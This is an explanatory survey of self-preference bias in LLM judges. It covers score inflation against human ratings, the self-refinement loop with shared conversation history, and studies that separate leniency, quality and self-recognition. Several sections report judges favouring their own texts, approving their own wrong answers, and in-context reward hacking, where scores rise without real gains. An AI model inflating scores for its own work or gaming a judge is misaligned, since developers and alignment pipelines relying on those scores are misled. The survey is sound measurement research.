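# Self-preference inflation in LLM judges and the effect of shared conversation history

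## LLM judges, conversation history and the score gap

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An *LLM judge* is an LLM asked to score, rank or criticise a text, and the *author* is the model that wrote or revised that text. When one model does both jobs, it often scores its own work higher than human raters do on the same scale. The *score gap* is the judge's score minus the human score, and a positive gap is *inflation*.

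Some inflation occurs even when the judge sees only the text. In many working systems, however, the judge comments on a draft, the author rewrites it, and the judge reviews it again. After a few rounds, one or both of them can read a history of earlier drafts, comments and scores. In a 2024 essay-editing experiment, the score gap was wider when the author and judge could read the same history.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

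A developer can make an LLM a judge with just a prompt (the text sent to the model). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes its judge prompts in full, and the one for grading a single answer is only a few lines long. Its instructions are to act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The question and answer follow. The model has to write a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format, so that a program can extract the number.

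The list of things to consider is a simple *rubric*. Other developers write much more explicit rubrics, and *FairJudge* (2026) lists several recent judges that use detailed ones.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads one question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues also tried adding a reference solution to the prompt, which helps with mathematics. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing many models takes a lot of judge calls. Scoring each answer separately takes fewer calls, but the scores can miss small differences between two answers and may shift when the developer changes the judge model.

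The choice of format also limits what a study can measure about inflation. A judge that scores every answer two points too high will show a large score gap, but in a pairwise comparison its leniency applies equally to both answers and cancels out. Pairwise results can therefore reveal favouritism but provide almost no information about leniency.

Developers accept all this because human evaluation is slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues note that an LLM judge scales and can provide reasons along with its scores. To test the quality of its verdicts, they collected answers from six models to 80 two-part questions and had 58 human labelers, mostly graduate students, vote on pairs of answers. Leaving out ties, the verdicts of GPT-4 (OpenAI's strongest model at the time) matched the humans' 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures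 drop to 66% and 63%, which is much less impressive but still above the 33% expected from random guessing.

Results like these helped spread the use of LLM judges. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft, which uses OpenAI's GPT models to assess the relevance of results from its search engine, Bing. Developers also use judges in alignment work, where the verdicts stand in for human preferences, so an inflated score can affect the next model as well as the reported results.

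### Messages, roles and history

A chat model doesn't remember what its user wrote five minutes ago the way a person does, although it seems to. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, so the developer sends the full conversation with every request. The model processes it from the top, produces one reply, and doesn't retain the conversation afterward.

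Both large providers now offer to store the conversation for the developer, but this changes only who keeps the text. OpenAI still bills all the earlier text in a stored chain of replies as input to each new request.

What the model receives is a list of messages, and each message carries a label, its *role*. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, defines the roles as follows:

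- *system*: messages from OpenAI itself
- *developer*: instructions from whoever built the application
- *user*: input from the end user, or any other data the developer wants to supply
- *assistant*: text that the model produced
- *tool*: output from a program, such as a search or a calculation

Companies use message roles slightly differently. In Anthropic's interface, the developer's standing instructions go in the system field. Most experiments with judges need only the system, user and assistant roles, with the rubric typically in the system message and the text to be graded in the user message. OpenAI compares its developer and user messages to a function and its arguments in a programming language. The comparison suits a judge prompt because the rubric stays fixed while the texts change.

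The application sets the role label, and both companies let developers send "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. An experimenter can therefore present an essay by a human or a rival model as the judge's own earlier message, or present the judge's own essay as text a user pasted in. The label could matter for reasons unrelated to quality, because under the *Model Spec* instructions in user messages have authority by default and assistant messages have none.

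*Conversation history* is the earlier messages (drafts, feedback, scores) that a model can read when it produces its next message. Because it is ordinary text placed before the latest request, an experimenter can include it, cut it, edit it or invent it. The experimenter can therefore test its effect by running the same judge on the same essay with and without it. This wouldn't be possible with a human teacher who had already read four drafts, because the experimenter couldn't remove the teacher's memory of them.

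*Context length* is how much history a model can read. Studies measure it in rounds of revision, conversational turns or *tokens*, the words and word fragments that make up a model's input. Every model has a limit, its *context window*, which OpenAI defines as the maximum number of tokens in a single request, including the model's output. When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds what the model can process, OpenAI truncates it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain.

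Conversation history might change a judge's verdict even though it is only text. There are hints in Zheng and colleagues' data that judges are sensitive to whatever else is in the prompt. They had one model answer each question twice to get pairs of very similar answers, then showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict for 65% of the pairs. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so for 23.8% and mostly picked whichever answer came first.

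A second test used ten mathematics questions, each judged twice with the order of the answers swapped. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases, including on a problem it could solve when asked separately. The wrong answer in the prompt seems to have misled it. When the researchers first had GPT-4 solve each problem alone and then supplied that solution as a reference, failures fell to 3 of 20. Both tests are small, use models from 2023, and involve no history of drafts, but they give reason to doubt that a judge will ignore the surrounding text.

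Withholding history also has a drawback. Zheng and colleagues first split the two turns of the two-part questions into separate prompts, and the judge had trouble locating the assistant's earlier reply. Showing the complete conversations in one prompt greatly reduced the problem. To decide whether a revision answers an earlier criticism, a judge needs that criticism in its prompt.

### The self-refinement loop

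The setting in which all of this comes together is *self-refinement*, a loop in which one model writes, criticises and rewrites its own output. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-REFINE*, gave the method its name and its standard form. It requires no training. The same model gets three different prompts, each with a few worked examples:

1. The model reads the task and writes a first draft.
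2. The model reads the task and the draft and writes feedback. The worked examples push it towards feedback that names a specific passage and proposes a concrete change.
3. The model reads the feedback and writes a new draft.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback contains a signal to stop (a high enough score, for instance) or the loop reaches its limit, which Madaan and colleagues set at four rounds.

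One round of judging and revising is an *iteration*. The two repeating steps don't read the same things, and this is easy to miss. Write M for the model and ‖ for "followed by", and number the drafts from zero:

feedbackₜ = M(feedback prompt ‖ task ‖ draftₜ)

draftₜ₊₁ = M(revision prompt ‖ task ‖ draft₀ ‖ feedback₀ ‖ … ‖ draftₜ ‖ feedbackₜ)

The first five calls to the model look like this:

| Call | Job | What the model reads | What it writes |
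|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | author | task | draft 0 |
| 2 | judge | task, draft 0 | feedback 0 |
| 3 | author | task, draft 0, feedback 0 | draft 1 |
| 4 | judge | task, draft 1 | feedback 1 |
| 5 | author | task, draft 0, feedback 0, draft 1, feedback 1 | draft 2 |

Madaan and colleagues kept the old drafts and feedback in the author's prompt so that the model could avoid repeating its mistakes, but the judge starts each call without that history. The method also allows draft 0 and feedback 0 to be added to call 4, so that the judge can read the same earlier iterations as the author. This condition is called *shared context*. A developer who runs the whole loop in one chat window gets it automatically, perhaps without having chosen it.

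Madaan and colleagues report that self-refinement improved results by an average of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks, compared with a single attempt by the same model. For dialogue responses, GPT-4's preference score rose from 25.4 to 74.6. Its mathematics score barely moved, from 92.9 to 93.1, because the feedback step rarely found errors. ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematical solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The researchers also examined 35 failures in code optimisation and mathematics by hand and attributed nearly all of them to bad feedback, which put the error in the wrong place in 33% of cases and suggested an inappropriate fix in 61%. The weak point of the loop is therefore the judge, which in mathematics typically approved work that deserved criticism.

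To measure improvement, Madaan and colleagues ran blind comparisons with human raters on a subset of outputs and also used GPT-4 as a proxy for human preference. They found that GPT-4 matched the human choices fairly well, 68% to 82% of the time depending on the task. But GPT-4 was also one of the models refining the outputs, and it may rate a text it revised to meet its own criticism more highly than other judges would.

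Dietz and colleagues show how large such a circular effect can get in search evaluation. They used an LLM judge named Umbrela to re-sort the results from systems entered in a 2024 evaluation, and the re-sorted results were better by human assessment. When they also used Umbrela to grade those results, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1, while the same systems scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels. The numbers don't transfer to essays, because the study involved no conversation and no model revising its own prose, but the pattern to look for is the same, with a real gain that appears much larger when the judge that guided the changes also grades them.

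This is why experiments on the loop usually need two judges. An *online judge* reads the conversation history and gives feedback that shapes the next draft. An *offline judge* is the same model scoring a single text without the history, and its scores don't affect later drafts. *In-context reward hacking* is a rise in the judge's score without a matching rise in real quality, and it happens within a conversation, without any training. It has occurred if the online judge's scores rise from draft to draft while human scores stay flat.

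### The first report of self-enhancement

Researchers have suspected LLM judges of favouring themselves for about as long as the method has existed. Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology and tested for it by comparing how often each of six models won pairwise contests under an LLM judge and under human voters. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it judged itself than when humans voted, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher. GPT-3.5, the third judge, didn't favour itself.

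Zheng and colleagues wrote that their study "cannot determine whether the models exhibit a self-enhancement bias", although later writers often treat their result as the discovery of self-preference. They noted that their data were limited, that the differences were small, and that the judges also favoured some other models relative to human voters. They explained that a proper test would involve rewriting an answer in another model's style and checking whether the verdict changes, but that it is hard to change an answer's style without changing its quality.

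Their caution seems right. A judge that prefers long answers would favour itself if it wrote long answers, but it would favour any other model that wrote them just as much. In the same paper, the researchers tested for this preference by padding 23 answers, repeating a list in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. Some of Claude-v1's 25% could easily come from a preference for length.

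### Leniency, self-preference and the conversation

A positive score gap can have several causes, which call for different experiments. In an invented example, human raters give 6 out of 10 to each of two essays, one by a stranger and one by the judge. The judge gives the stranger's essay 7. It gives its own essay 7.5 when it reads the essay alone, and 8.5 when it reads it at the end of a long exchange of drafts and feedback. The final gap between the judge's score for its own essay and the human score is 2.5 points.

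One of those points is leniency, since the stranger got it too. Measuring leniency requires human scores for texts by several authors. The next half point is *self-preference*, the part of a judge's favour toward its own texts that their quality and the judge's general leniency don't explain. Measuring it requires texts of comparable quality by other authors, a requirement Zheng and colleagues could not meet. The last point comes from the conversation, and measuring it requires keeping the text the same while changing the history.

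In real data, a shared conversation history could raise a judge's scores in two ways. It might raise them only for the judge's own drafts, which would amplify self-preference. Or the judge might become more lenient towards any author after four rounds of giving advice and seeing it followed. That would still be a problem for anyone who relies on the scores, but it wouldn't be self-preference. Telling the two apart requires having the judge work through the same rounds with a different model as the author.

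## Measuring self-preference against human scores

In the invented example above, human raters gave both essays a 6, so any difference between the judge's scores had to come from the judge. Real texts are rarely so evenly matched. A strong model writes better answers than a weak one on average, so when it prefers its own answers, it may be right. This *quality confound* makes much of the early evidence for self-preference hard to interpret.

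### From one gap to a difference between gaps

Suppose a judge scores its own texts 1.4 points higher than human raters do on a ten-point scale. That could be because the judge is lenient toward all texts. A researcher could instead ignore human scores and compare the judge's scores for its own texts with its scores for other models' texts. If its own texts score 1.5 points higher, general leniency can't explain the difference, but its texts may be better.

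Combining the two comparisons deals with both problems, at least in principle. Statisticians call the method *difference-in-differences*:

self-preference = (judge's score − human score, for the judge's own texts) − (judge's score − human score, for other models' texts)

Here it is with invented numbers:

| | Judge's average | Human average | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own texts | 8.4 | 7.0 | +1.4 |
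| Other models' texts | 6.9 | 6.0 | +0.9 |
| Difference | +1.5 | +1.0 | **+0.5** |

The judge scores other models' texts 0.9 points too high, and the humans also rate the judge's own texts a full point above the others. That leaves half a point of self-preference, roughly a third of what either simple comparison suggests. Statistics that use only the judge's own texts, such as the bias and skewness figures in Xu and colleagues' translation experiment, cover only the top row of this table.

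The quality confound is easy to see in data from recent models. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026), ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, picked story ingredients from a fixed pool of 200 one-sentence descriptions. Each model made 30 selections of 20 items, and then every model scored all 300 selections on a 7-point scale without knowing who had made them. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the other models' selections, the largest raw difference of the ten, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Grok 4.3 scored its own selections 0.67 points lower than the others'.

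Chae and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that controlled for the quality of each model's selections and each judge's severity. The average advantage for a judge's own selections was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they dropped two judges that gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores. They also found no significant self-preference when they kept all ten judges and let the effect vary by judge.

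This is good evidence that raw differences mislead, but weaker evidence that self-preference doesn't exist, because the models selected ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. There were also no human scores, so any taste shared by all ten judges would count as quality.

Difference-in-differences can also mislead, because it assumes that a judge's leniency adds the same number of points to good and bad texts. Suppose a judge always gives 5 points plus half the human score, whoever wrote the text. It gives a 7 to a text that humans rate at 4 and a 9 to a text that humans rate at 8, so its scores are 3 points and 1 point above the human ones. This judge has no self-preference, but the formula gives +2 if its own texts are the weaker ones and −2 if they are the stronger ones.

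### A regression on human ratings

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, get around this with a *regression*, which fits the judge's scores as a sum of several influences and estimates the size of each. In words, their equation is:

judge's score = baseline + this judge's leniency + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the text) + λ (if a relative of the judge wrote it) + an adjustment for the criterion + random error

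γ is the number of extra points a judge gives a text because the judge wrote it. The slope β is how much the judge's score rises for each point of increase in the human score, and it would be 0.5 for the scale-squeezing judge above. If β is 1 and no related models are involved, the equation reduces to difference-in-differences. In one of the paper's simulated examples, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, on a scale where 1 is the top score. A text that humans rate at 0.5 then gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if it didn't.

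The λ term covers models from the same family, such as Claude v2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It matters because a judge that also favours other models in its family would raise the comparison group's scores, making its self-preference look smaller than it is.

Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, mostly questions and summarisation tasks. Three trained raters scored each of the 5,364 answers on six criteria, including helpfulness, completeness and faithfulness to the source, and the average of their scores was the human score. The same nine models then judged all the answers with the same rubric.

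GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers significantly more harshly than those of other models, especially on faithfulness, where human scores differed little between the models. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

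The effects are around 0.02 points. Most of the average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so a difference of that size can change whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher.

These estimates depend on some fairly strong assumptions:

- The average human rating is an unbiased measure of quality.
- The judge's scores rise in a straight line with the human scores, at the same rate for its own texts and for others'.
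- Apart from self-preference, the judge and the humans have the same biases, for example about length or style.
- The steps on a rating scale can stand in for numbers, so that moving from 2 to 3 means as much as moving from 4 to 5.

The assumption about shared biases seems the most doubtful. For instance, the preference for long answers that Zheng and colleagues found in some judges could be mistaken for self-preference here too. Judges and humans seem to treat length differently. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of a response's verbosity correlated with its actual length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters of the same responses.

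Spiliopoulou and colleagues added a term for length to their model, and their estimates barely changed. They also tried a curved relationship instead of a straight line, a model designed for ordered ratings, and a version that excluded the weakest models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still showed self-preference in every check, although it shrank slightly when the weakest models were excluded. None of these checks rules out the possibility that the judges favor some other feature of style.

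Random errors in the human ratings flatten the estimated slope β, so the regression doesn't correct enough for quality. If a judge's answers are better than average, γ then includes some of their quality advantage. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variable human ratings can inflate their estimates. It's a little worrying that the estimates were positive for two of the strongest models and negative for one of the weakest, since this error would produce that pattern. But the estimate was also positive for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, and the results were similar when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with the average scores of judges from other families.

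### Unrelated judges as the comparison

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, use other judges as the control group. Their benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers to 243 instructions in seven languages. For each pair, a human annotator chose the better answer or declared a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve LLM judges did the same, seeing each pair in both orders. For every judge that had a relative among the models that wrote the answers, the researchers calculated:

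(judge's preference for the relative − human preference for it) − (the same excess for six unrelated control judges)

The control judges are versions of Qwen, Gemini, DeepSeek and Phi. If LLM judges in general score a model's style higher than humans do, the controls will too, and the subtraction removes that shared difference. The results below are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

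| Judge | Model that wrote the answers | Language | Overall quality | Mean of five criteria | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 | English | +12.5 | +11.0 | +8.8 to +13.4 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini | six others | +6.9 | +5.3 | +3.9 to +6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | English | −10.6 | −7.0 | −8.7 to −5.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | itself | six others | +8.1 | +10.0 | +8.4 to +11.5 |
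| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3 Opus | English | +12.3 | +6.3 | +5.0 to +7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | six others | +5.8 | +7.6 | +5.3 to +10.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3 70B | English | +11.9 | +5.3 | +3.7 to +7.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | itself | six others | −0.4 | −3.2 | −5.6 to −1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3 70B | English | +9.0 | +6.2 | +4.5 to +8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | six others | +1.1 | −1.3 | −4.1 to +1.2 |
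| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 70B | English | +1.7 | +5.2 | +2.6 to +7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | six others | +10.0 | +5.3 | +3.0 to +8.0 |

Nine of the twelve averages are clearly positive, but only two rows show a model judging its own answers. GPT-4o-mini overrates its own by 10 points, and Llama 3.3 70B underrates its own by 3. The table therefore mostly measures preference for models in the same family, though GPT-4o-mini underrates answers from GPT-4, which is in its family.

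The English answers come from older models than the answers in French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba, so a difference between a judge's English and non-English rows could come from the language or from the models that wrote the answers. The table also pools those six languages, so it can't show whether a judge favours related models more in Hindi than in French.

The effect also varied by criterion, averaging 5.7 points for overall quality and 5.3 for naturalness, but only 1.7 for safety. Mikhailov and colleagues report a similar pattern in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), where self-preference was stronger for subjective criteria such as tone than for ones that are easier to check, such as whether a response followed its instructions.

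The human labels affect this measure less than the formula suggests. If the judge and the controls rule on exactly the same pairs, the human preference is the same in both brackets and cancels out. It makes a difference only because some judges failed to give usable verdicts on some pairs. Phi-4-mini, one of the controls, gave valid verdicts in both orders only 54.6% of the time. So the table mostly shows how much more a judge favors a related model's answers than unrelated judges do.

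Comparing a judge with control judges accounts for answer quality reasonably well, since they all score the same answers. But it can't detect inflation that all LLM judges share. It also treats the control judges' scores as neutral, even though some of those judges are much weaker than GPT-5. A strong judge may give a related model's answers higher scores because of real strengths that Phi-4-mini fails to detect.

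### Tasks with a right answer

Some tasks don't need human opinion because a program can check the answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used three sets of such tasks: competition-style mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice factual questions (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, ranging from a very small Llama model to GPT-4o. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as a tie.

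They then looked at the pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong, and calculated two rates:

- *Legitimate self-preference*: when the judge chose its own answer, how often was that answer the right one?
- *Harmful self-preference*: when the judge's own answer was the wrong one, how often did it choose that answer anyway?

Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest of the judges, had a legitimate rate of about 97% on the mathematics problems and a harmful rate of 86%. Both can be high because they have different denominators. The legitimate rate is a share of the judge's votes for itself, while the harmful rate is a share of the pairs in which its own answer was wrong. In a hypothetical case, a judge has the right answer in 180 pairs and the wrong one in 20, and it chooses its own answer in 175 of the 180 and 17 of the 20. Its legitimate rate is 91% (175 of 192) and its harmful rate is 85%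 (17 of 20). The legitimate rate is high despite the harmful votes because the judge is wrong in so few pairs.

Across the judges, models that solved more problems were also better at picking the right answer, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the task. These models voted for their own answers more often, and those votes were mostly justified. But they were also more likely to vote for their own answers when those answers were wrong, at least in mathematics and factual knowledge (the trend was weaker for code). Having the judge reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced harmful self-preference, and models trained to produce long chains of reasoning had the lowest rates.

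This separates quality from favouritism much more cleanly than human ratings do, but it covers only correctness. Chen and colleagues argue that the results should carry over to writing such as persuasive essays, since these also contain checkable facts and logic. That seems plausible for the factual parts, but two essays with no errors can still differ a lot in quality, and the experiment doesn't test how a judge would choose between them.

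### When the judge would have made the mistake anyway

The harmful rate can also include errors that don't come from favouritism, because a judge can only show harmful self-preference on questions it is bad at. If a judge wrongly works out that the answer to a problem is 12, it will probably prefer a response that ends in 12, whoever wrote it. If it has no idea and votes at random, it will choose its own wrong answer half the time.

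Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, add the missing control. For each question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer, they find another model whose answer was also worse than that reference. This other model is the *proxy*. The judge votes twice, once with its own answer in the pair and once with the proxy's answer in its place, and the measure is:

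excess = (probability that the judge votes for its own worse answer) − (probability that it votes for the proxy's worse answer)

On the mathematics problems it got wrong, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own answer with an average probability of 54.1%. (This isn't directly comparable with Chen and colleagues' 86%, which counts final verdicts instead of probabilities.) Qwen voted for the proxy's wrong answers with a probability of about 34%, 20 points lower. Llama 3.1 70B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 28.3%, which was 2.1 points lower than for the proxy's. An ordinary measure of harmful self-preference would have flagged both models, but only Qwen favoured its own mistakes over another model's. Even for Qwen, the comparison covers only 20 questions.

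Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to reruns of four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues, using 16 models and nine datasets. Only 51% of the earlier examples remained statistically significant. The control removed 89.6% of the "self-preference probability mass", leaving 10.4%. This is clear from the rest of the paper, but the abstract's wording suggests that the examples that remained significant contain almost all of the effect.

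The 51% figure comes from the paper's main results table, which has 54 combinations of a judge and a dataset. In 28 of them, the judge favours its own worse answers over the proxy's by more than chance would explain. The 89.6% figure is the average share of the originally measured self-preference that disappears after subtracting the proxy votes. So about half of the judges' results still show some favouritism, but most of what the earlier studies measured was judges failing on hard questions.

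The average reduction also covers widely varying results, including tests in which the effect vanished or reversed, which raise the average. In the 28 tests that stay significant, about a quarter of the original effect remains, based on a simple average of the table's rows. Estimating that a tenth remains is therefore too low for the judges that do favour themselves and too high for those that don't.

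Some of the effects that remain under the new control are large. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, seven of the eleven judges still favoured themselves significantly, and Llama 3.3 70B had an excess of 23.3 points. In mathematics, only two of the eleven did. In news summarisation the effect reversed, and GPT-4 was about 18 to 23 points *less* likely to vote for its own worse summary than for another model's. Step-by-step reasoning, which had looked like a remedy, gave inconsistent results under the new control, and Qwen models seemed to favour themselves more when they used it. Perhaps such reasoning mainly helps judges get hard questions right.

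One objection is that the proxy's answer might be much worse than the judge's, even though both lose to the reference, so a judge could prefer its own answer for good reasons. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges and their proxies had similar success rates overall, with a correlation of 0.85. When they restricted the proxies to answers with the same mistake as the judge's, the results were consistent but less precise. This check is fairly convincing for mathematics but less so for open-ended tasks, where they relied on other LLMs to decide which answer was worse.

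If the proxy is a related model that the judge also favours, subtracting the votes for it will instead understate self-preference. The researchers call what the control removes "uncertainty", which may be a little too narrow, since the control removes confident mistakes as well as guesses.

### What human ratings can and cannot anchor

Essays, translations and advice usually have no answer key, which leaves human ratings as the standard, though an unreliable one. In the data of Spiliopoulou and colleagues, all three raters agreed 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, averaged only 0.28. The two figures differ so much because most answers got high marks, so the raters would often have agreed by chance. Alpha was 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness and about 0.15 for conciseness and logical robustness. When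 a more experienced team rated a sample of the same answers, its average ratings had a correlation of just 0.33 with the regular team's.

A large sample can average out random disagreement between raters, but not a bias they share. It still helps to know how much the raters disagree. Mikhailov and colleagues can't calculate this because they had one annotator label each comparison, followed by a review.

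The wording of the rubric affects both the judge's scores and the human ones. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three versions of their judge prompt, and the same judge came first under all three in only 4 of 35 combinations of language and criterion. The human labels look just as sensitive to interpretation. On naturalness, defined as being more human-like, annotators declared a tie in 95.1% of the French comparisons and 2.5% of the Hindi ones, even though the instructions were nearly the same and the same five models wrote the answers. The French and Hindi annotators probably had different ideas of what counts as a difference, although the models may write equally natural French. A judge that rarely declares ties would then look badly biased in French and quite accurate in Hindi.

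Human raters and LLM judges may also use a scale differently even when they have the same rubric. A judge that gives nearly everything close to full marks has little room to favour its own texts, so a small score gap may only reflect the top of the scale. Chae and colleagues dropped two judges that had this kind of problem. Including them would have produced a significant self-preference effect in the main analysis.

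*Blinding*, which means hiding who wrote a text, works better for human raters than for LLM judges. Human raters have no stake in unlabelled answers, but an LLM judge can still recognize its own habits after the researcher removes the names. Chae and colleagues had ten models select sentences they hadn't written, and found that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection with 50.7% accuracy, against 10% by chance. In a revision loop, human raters also shouldn't know which draft they are reading, because they may expect the fourth version to be better than the first.

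A panel of other models is an imperfect substitute for human annotators. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), the combined verdicts of three LLMs gave one model a win rate of 66% over another, close to the 63% from human annotators. But the panel and the humans agreed on only 74 of the 100 individual comparisons, so much of the disagreement cancelled out in the totals. Mikhailov and colleagues found that their five best judges agreed with each other considerably more than they agreed with the humans. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator rejected it.

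Testing whether an LLM judge's scores are inflated requires comparing them with human scores. A panel of LLM judges can show that one judge rates its own texts higher than the other judges do, but not how far all of them are from human opinion.

Experiments that change only the conversation history avoid some of these problems, because the essay's human score stays the same and cancels out in the subtraction. Comparing different drafts still requires human raters, because the fourth draft might actually be better.

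## Why a model favours its own text without any shared history

A judge that reads one essay in an empty conversation has only the essay to go on. If it still gives its own work extra credit, something in the text must be responsible. Researchers disagree about what that is, and their explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | How it would work | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | The judge detects that a text is its own and favours it for that reason | Disguising the author weakens the preference, and better recognition strengthens it |
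| Familiarity | The judge favours text that it finds easy to predict, and its own text usually is | Equally predictable text by another author gets the same favour |
| Style and training data | Training shapes both how a model writes and what it likes as a judge | Rewriting all texts in one style weakens the preference, and models with similar training favour each other |
| Shared taste | LLM judges in general like the same model-written prose | A model's texts do no better with that model than with other judges |

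These explanations overlap. A judge might recognise its own essay because the wording is predictable, and the wording might be predictable because of the model's training data. Most of the experiments therefore support more than one explanation.

### Self-recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. Recognition here means only that a model can tell its own text from other texts, and does not imply that it has a sense of self.

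The judges were Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The texts were summaries of news articles from two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also include human-written summaries. A judge read an article and two summaries, one of them its own. One prompt asked which summary was better, and a separate prompt asked which one the judge had written. The researchers recorded the probability the judge assigned to each option and averaged it over both orders of the summaries.

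GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human ones. When GPT-4 was shown a single summary and asked whether it had written it, it nearly always answered no, even when the right answer was yes. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to answer yes regardless of the author. All three models were worse at recognising their own summaries when shown one at a time, and a judge in a revision loop usually scores drafts this way.

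All three models preferred their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was written by a human. Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings of quality, so they checked indirectly whether quality explained the preference. If two models judge the same pairs, with one summary from each model, purely on quality, the shares they give to their own summaries should add up to 1. The actual sums were higher.

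This argument works only if both judges are competent. Suppose GPT-4 writes better summaries than Llama 2 and gives its own a share of 0.8. If Llama 2 can't tell which summaries are better, it gives its own 0.5, and the two shares add up to 1.3 even though neither model favours its own text. This is plausible, because Llama 2 reversed its preference in 89% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the summaries.

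The main experiment used *fine-tuning*, further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. After 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Their preference for those summaries also rose, and across the fine-tuned models it increased roughly linearly with recognition. The effect of training on one news collection also carried over to the other.

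Panickssery and colleagues found that judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries to the fine-tuned models', so better writing is unlikely to justify the fine-tuned models' preference for their own summaries. They also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and these models showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference.

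The unrelated tasks rule out the possibility that any fine-tuning raises preference and leaves recognition unchanged. But if training a model to compare vowel counts shifts recognition and preference together, a third factor may be shifting both, and confidence is a plausible candidate. The researchers report that models trained on recognition gave more extreme probabilities in pairwise comparisons, which alone could push the average recognition and preference scores further from 0.5.

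The results for individual summaries are also inconclusive. GPT-3.5's confidence that an XSUM summary was its own correlated with its preference for that summary at 0.41 before training and 0.74 after training on 500 XSUM examples. In Llama 2, the correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.58. Panickssery and colleagues describe their results as initial evidence for a causal link, which seems about right.

Since then the evidence for self-recognition has become less consistent. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites later work by Davidson and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. Even in 2024 the result depended on the task. Panickssery and colleagues mention an earlier test with ten-sentence fables in which GPT-4 did worse than chance and worse than GPT-3.5. A model could still respond to cues in its own writing that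 it can't use when asked directly, but that differs from favouring a text because it recognises the text as its own.

### Disguising the author

Panickssery and colleagues suggested testing this more directly by altering a text until the judge no longer recognises it and then checking whether the preference goes away. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind, in which replacing just two words with synonyms significantly reduced self-recognition, especially in the stronger models.

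When a judge's own answer was objectively the worse one, swapping in two synonyms made the judge vote for it less often, so accuracy rose, as the recognition explanation predicts. The result also suggests that judges recognise their own text by shallow cues, since two synonyms don't change an answer's argument or structure.

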